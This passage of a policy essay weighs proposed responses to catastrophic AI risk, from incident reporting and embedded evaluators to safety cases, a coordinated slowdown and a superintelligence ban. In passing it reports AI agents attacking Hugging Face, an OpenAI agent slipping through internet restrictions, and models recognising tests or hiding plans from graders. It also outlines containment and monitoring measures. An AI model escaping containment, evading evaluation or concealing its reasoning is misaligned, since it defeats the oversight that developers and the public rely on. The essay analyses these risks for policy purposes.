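| Safety cases before training | A model could soon do serious damage while still in training, and present checks may not prevent it (capability, containment, governance) | Extinction; a date for superintelligence |
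| A coordinated slowdown | Capabilities are outrunning safeguards, a failure could be disastrous, extra time would help, and companies will not slow down enough alone (all four kinds) | Extinction, if the slowdown is cheap enough |
| An international ban on superintelligence | Superintelligence is feasible, nobody can ensure that people would keep control of their future, the loss would be permanent, milder measures would fail, and countries could enforce a ban (all four kinds) | Literal extinction; a near date |

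### Why the rows differ

Of the proposed responses, better security for test environments requires the least agreement. People dispute whether the attack on Hugging Face was mainly a security failure or an alignment failure, but a stronger barrier helps in either case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the company's changes since July. OpenAI now thinks frontier models should train without live internet access, and it has disconnected whole clusters of machines. It also has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. These precautions would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

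The case for a duty to report incidents also depends on a claim about governance, that companies will not always warn victims quickly unless the law requires it. OpenAI did not disclose the Medicare breach for weeks. Companies have a reason to stay silent, because one that reports incidents looks less safe than one that does not. OpenAI itself asked Congress in September to make incident reporting mandatory (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

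This measure depends on few claims, which helps it politically. President Trump opposes binding AI rules and can veto a bill. Congress needs 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. According to the 80,000 Hours podcast *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Democrats will have at least 250 and 56. Even if they all voted together, they could need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The podcast's host, Rob Wiblin, sees some signs that incident reporting could win that much support. A bill that made sense only to people who expect extinction would be much harder to pass.

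Placing evaluators inside a company is more intrusive than a duty to report, so it depends on the stronger claim that such a duty isn't enough because companies don't always know what to report. OpenAI was slow to notice the Medicare breach, as Anthropic was with its January incident, and the claim doesn't require that either company lied. Banks already work alongside resident government supervisors, and people can approve of this without believing that a bank could cause human extinction. Finding the evaluators is the harder problem. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* refers to METR's "monopoly on trust", and a system that relies on one small organisation would miss whatever that organisation missed.

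Requiring safety cases before training depends on a claim about the near future. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, recounts how an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions in September and queried a public chatbot. That did little harm, and alone it would hardly justify delaying a very expensive training run. Supporters of the measure have to think that a more capable model could do far more harm through a similar gap, though not that it could kill everyone. A check just before release would come too late if the danger arose during training.

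The case for a slowdown also depends on a claim that people often leave out, that someone would use the extra time well. Otherwise, a slowdown only delays the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, tried to address this in a proposal in November. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), developers would agree not to cross a common limit until their ability to monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. He would set the limit partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or fragment of a word. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

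Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed a different trigger. If a developer's model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer would pause, and other developers would pause related work until adequate safeguards were in place. This proposal depends on the tests detecting the danger, which they may miss if models can recognise tests. It does not depend on the general claim that AI is moving too fast, because developers pause only when a model fails.

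The case for a ban depends on more claims than the case for any other response, but it doesn't require a risk of extinction. The risk of permanent disempowerment would be enough, as would the risk of a few people using obedient AI to rule everyone else. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts part of this argument, stating that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. But OpenAI proposes limits that can change as safety methods improve. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Supporters of a permanent ban have to believe that no future safety method could be good enough, or that nobody should have such power even if one were.

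Supporters of a ban on superintelligence also have to believe that a ban could work. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new AI model looks the same from the outside as one answering users' questions, so inspectors would have to go inside. People who have drafted such an agreement accept that it would mean giving up some useful AI, risking leaks of sensitive information and creating some openings for authoritarian rule, but they consider the alternative worse. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible would see no benefit from the ban to justify these losses and risks.

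### Amodei's forecast and his three proposals

Anthropic's chief executive published the best-known plan for a slowdown, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), four days after Coxon's thread. His first reason for it is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer because it helps to build its successors, and his second is the attack on Hugging Face.

He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm as misaligned as the July agents but more capable could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller). The damage might reach hundreds of billions of dollars. This would be a disaster, but he does not describe it as extinction.

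The forecast period runs from March to September 2027. If no botnet appears in that time, he could still be right, because he wrote only that a swarm "could be capable" of creating one. Researchers could test that capability more directly by running agents on a large simulated network.

Amodei then proposes embedded evaluators, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. These proposals depend on his forecast to very different degrees.

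The evaluators would be just as useful if the forecast were wrong. They would check whether a company follows its own safety practices and reports its incidents, and the events of 2026 already give reason to check both. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes the co-founder as saying that evaluators can do this "at the level of nuts and bolts". They could also tell outsiders whether the forecast was coming true.

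Companies could coordinate on common safety standards, for example on how to isolate a test, and on limits to the rate of progress. The standards would remain justified for the same reasons as better security, but the limits need a larger danger to justify them. Even if no swarm could take over the internet, his concern about AI speeding up its own development could still justify the limits. If both concerns were mistaken, little would justify them, and customers would wait longer for better products without getting much safety in return.

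The Anthropic CEO's proposal for global coordination has four levels, according to The New Indian Express, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons up to a full pause. Without the forecast, the case for the bioweapons ban would still hold because the ban concerns what people do with AI, but a pause would need some other argument for expecting a catastrophe. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* reports that he considers a global agreement of that kind unlikely.

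The forecast could also be wrong about the timing. If swarms became that capable in three years instead of one, all three proposals would still be justified and governments would have more time to negotiate. If it took only three months, treaties and most laws would come too late.

The plan also contains a tension that doesn't depend on any forecast about agents. Amodei wants democracies to slow down while keeping as large a lead over China as possible, partly through controls on chips. The New Indian Express compares this with a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's outcomes, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. This outcome ends if the other side comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but not if its supply of chips is cut. If that is right, the plan should put more effort into sharing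 evidence of the danger with China. But the model is simplified, and a country with fewer chips would still advance more slowly.

Other critics object to the person making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but he asks why the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. This is a good reason to have public officials choose the evaluators and set the limits, but it doesn't affect whether a swarm could take over the internet.

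In November, Amodei moved some way towards this in his second essay, which outlines legislation. According to Common Dreams, the measures include mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, independent tests backed by government power to block a model, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes passages in which Amodei opposes any weakening of companies' existing legal liability and wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz supports both positions but finds even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

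The effect of the waiting period depends on whether the claim about capability is true. Suppose it takes four months to develop each generation of AI using the last one. A wait of two to three months would stretch the cycle to six or seven months, slowing progress by roughly a third to two fifths. If AI cut the development time to one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle to three or four months and slow progress by two thirds or more. The rule therefore has a fairly small effect if self-improvement never takes off and a much larger one if it does. A company might weaken the rule by using older models to do the research during the wait. Safety experts also told Common Dreams that the proposals as a whole would not stop the most dangerous advances.

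### Who has to prove what

Coxon asked the people building superintelligence to show that it would not kill everyone, rather than proving that it would. Shifting the burden of proof needs its own justification, because it is not evidence of danger. A reasonable one is that developers create the risk and hold most of the information about it, while everyone else shares the loss. Neither the request nor this justification depends on the exact probability of a disaster.

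The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin, because it can then decide whether an agent goes into use. Suppose a company tests a new agent 300 times and it never tries to escape. If the runs are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the true rate of escape attempts is below about 1%. If critics have to prove that the agent is dangerous, they can't do so with this result, and the company can go ahead. If the company instead has to prove that the rate is below one in a million, it can't go ahead, because it would need about three million runs without an escape attempt.

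A rule can also set the burden of proof so high that nobody could meet it. Developers can't test a superintelligence that doesn't exist, so requiring conclusive proof before they build one works as a ban. Supporters of such a rule should argue openly for a ban if they want one, or say what evidence would meet a demanding but achievable standard.

Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to have specified protections in place if a model gains a certain capability, and to delay the model if necessary. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, the developer would have to ensure that customers could not easily get it to do so. People who disagree about when models will gain a capability can still agree on the promise. But they need to agree on how to detect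 the capability, and the developer has to keep the promise when doing so becomes expensive.

A safety case puts the burden more fully on the developer, who has to argue that the system is safe rather than wait for a test to show that it isn't. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats a safety case as an argument for deploying a system, but OpenAI wants to apply it earlier. In September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" for now, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody has studied.

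The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines that call for records of agents' actions that nobody can later alter, and monitors that can automatically pause a training run. OpenAI also wants graders not to see a model's chain of thought, so that models do not learn to hide their plans. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would have to approve a run, and staff would record any dissent beforehand.

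These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. Zvi thinks they would be a great improvement, but that following all of them would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also quotes a sharper objection from Sean Heelan, a security researcher, who thinks OpenAI assumes that training must go ahead while it tries to minimise incidents. Heelan thinks a company should train only if it can guarantee that its models will not interfere with other people's systems. OpenAI would presumably answer that nobody can give an absolute guarantee. Airlines and power stations can't either, but their regulators still decide in advance how much risk is acceptable rather than relying on the operator to do its best.

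The main claim of a published safety case may be broader than its contents support. In April 2026, six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the main claim was very broad, while the case itself appeared to cover only severe harm from misalignment. The reviewers could not tell whether the case was meant to include a person misusing a scheming model, or harm from ordinary mistakes. A manager who read only the main claim might therefore approve a use that the argument and evidence never addressed.

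### Precaution and resilience

People who agree on all of this may still disagree about how to act when the probability is unknown. The argument for precaution is that extinction is permanent, whereas a government that delays AI unnecessarily can speed up later. It can therefore make sense to accept a known loss to avoid a small chance of an irreversible one, even before the evidence is complete.

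A rough calculation shows how much depends on the outcome being extinction. Suppose a one-year slowdown would delay medical advances and cost two million lives. Counting only people alive today, the slowdown would save more lives than it cost if it lowered the probability of extinction by more than:

2 million ÷ 8.3 billion ≈ 0.024%

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, the median concerned participant finished with a 20% risk of catastrophe by 2100. If all of that risk were extinction, a slowdown would have to remove only about a thousandth of it to justify its cost. With the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12%, it would have to remove a fifth. If the worst plausible disaster would instead kill ten million people, the slowdown would have to lower its probability by 20 percentage points, which is much harder to believe. The case for a slowdown therefore depends on the claim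 about extinction unless the slowdown's cost is low enough.

The figure of two million deaths is invented, and the calculation assumes that a slowdown reduces the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor challenge this kind of assumption in AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary, though very important, technology. They would then expect familiar harms, such as inequality. For example, if only a few licensed companies could build advanced AI, everyone else would depend on them, and one flaw could affect a whole economy at once.

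They propose resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks, together with research to reduce the uncertainty. A resilient society is better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its cause. For example, hospitals that can work without computers for a week are safer from a rogue AI agent, a criminal gang and a faulty update.

Resilience has the clear advantage of needing almost no forecast. It would also make some routes to a takeover harder, because an AI that had to defeat many separate defences would have more chances to fail. However, recovery is impossible after extinction, and very unlikely if AI systems control the institutions that would organise it. Precaution aims to avoid irreversible losses, but a permanent system of worldwide inspection could also do irreversible damage if a dictator took control of it, so the principle can count against a ban as well as for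 one.

The two sides have less to argue about before they reach those extremes. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement with three authors of *AI 2027*, the scenario that ends in extinction, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini, who had brought them together. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, list eleven points of agreement. On policy, they agree that:

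- Alignment is unsolved, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and have other ways to control it.
- Today's AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, including data centres, nuclear weapons and government decisions.
- The law should require frontier developers to be open about their safety measures, independent auditors should examine models during training as well as afterwards, and whistleblowers should have stronger protection.
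- Governments need enough technical expertise to follow what the industry is doing.
- The spread of useful AI through the economy is generally good.
- A rapid, secret improvement in AI capabilities would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Several of these points closely match the middle rows of the table. The statement supports reporting, outside audits, and a requirement close to a safety case, that developers publish detailed reasons for believing their systems are safe. None of its eleven points calls for a slowdown or a ban. *AI 2027* predicts that other forms of control will fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to remain useful. The signatories all signed before the incidents of 2026, and at the time they also agreed that AI able to do virtually everything people can do would probably not arrive before 2029. At least two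 of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, have since moved their forecasts much closer. That gives them a reason to want measures beyond those in the statement, but it gives nobody a reason to drop any that it contains.

### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Critics have long argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs. If the critics are right, even accurate warnings have this drawback.

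Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total and registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how much various risks worried them.

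Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did throughout. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. But the participants read a few headlines once, and the experiments did not measure the effect of years of such coverage.

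Surveys of the public also leave open a different version of the criticism, which is about political influence. Legislatures have limited time and regulators have limited budgets, so attention to one risk can displace attention to another, even if individual people can worry about both. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described how Open Philanthropy, which also funded much of the research on extinction risk, was paying for fellows who worked on AI policy in Congress and government agencies. Critics feared that this would steer lawmakers towards distant dangers and away from present ones. Warnings can also give AI companies more influence, since officials who hear that the technology might kill everyone tend to turn to the people who understand it. To find out whether any of this has happened, researchers would have to compare what legislators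 spent their time on before and after the warnings became prominent.

Events in 2026 point more towards the concerns reinforcing each other, at least in the United States. On ChinaTalk, the writer Jasmine Sun described how anger about data centres merged with fear of misaligned agents after the attack on Hugging Face. She had been unsure this would happen because many people on the left distrusted the safety researchers and saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. This is one observer's impression, but a court case shows how different concerns can be combined. Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until it had guardrails approved by a third party. Zvi reports that the filing relied on OpenAI's own admission that AI poses an existential risk, and that the attorney general also demanded that the company stop selling ChatGPT to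 children.
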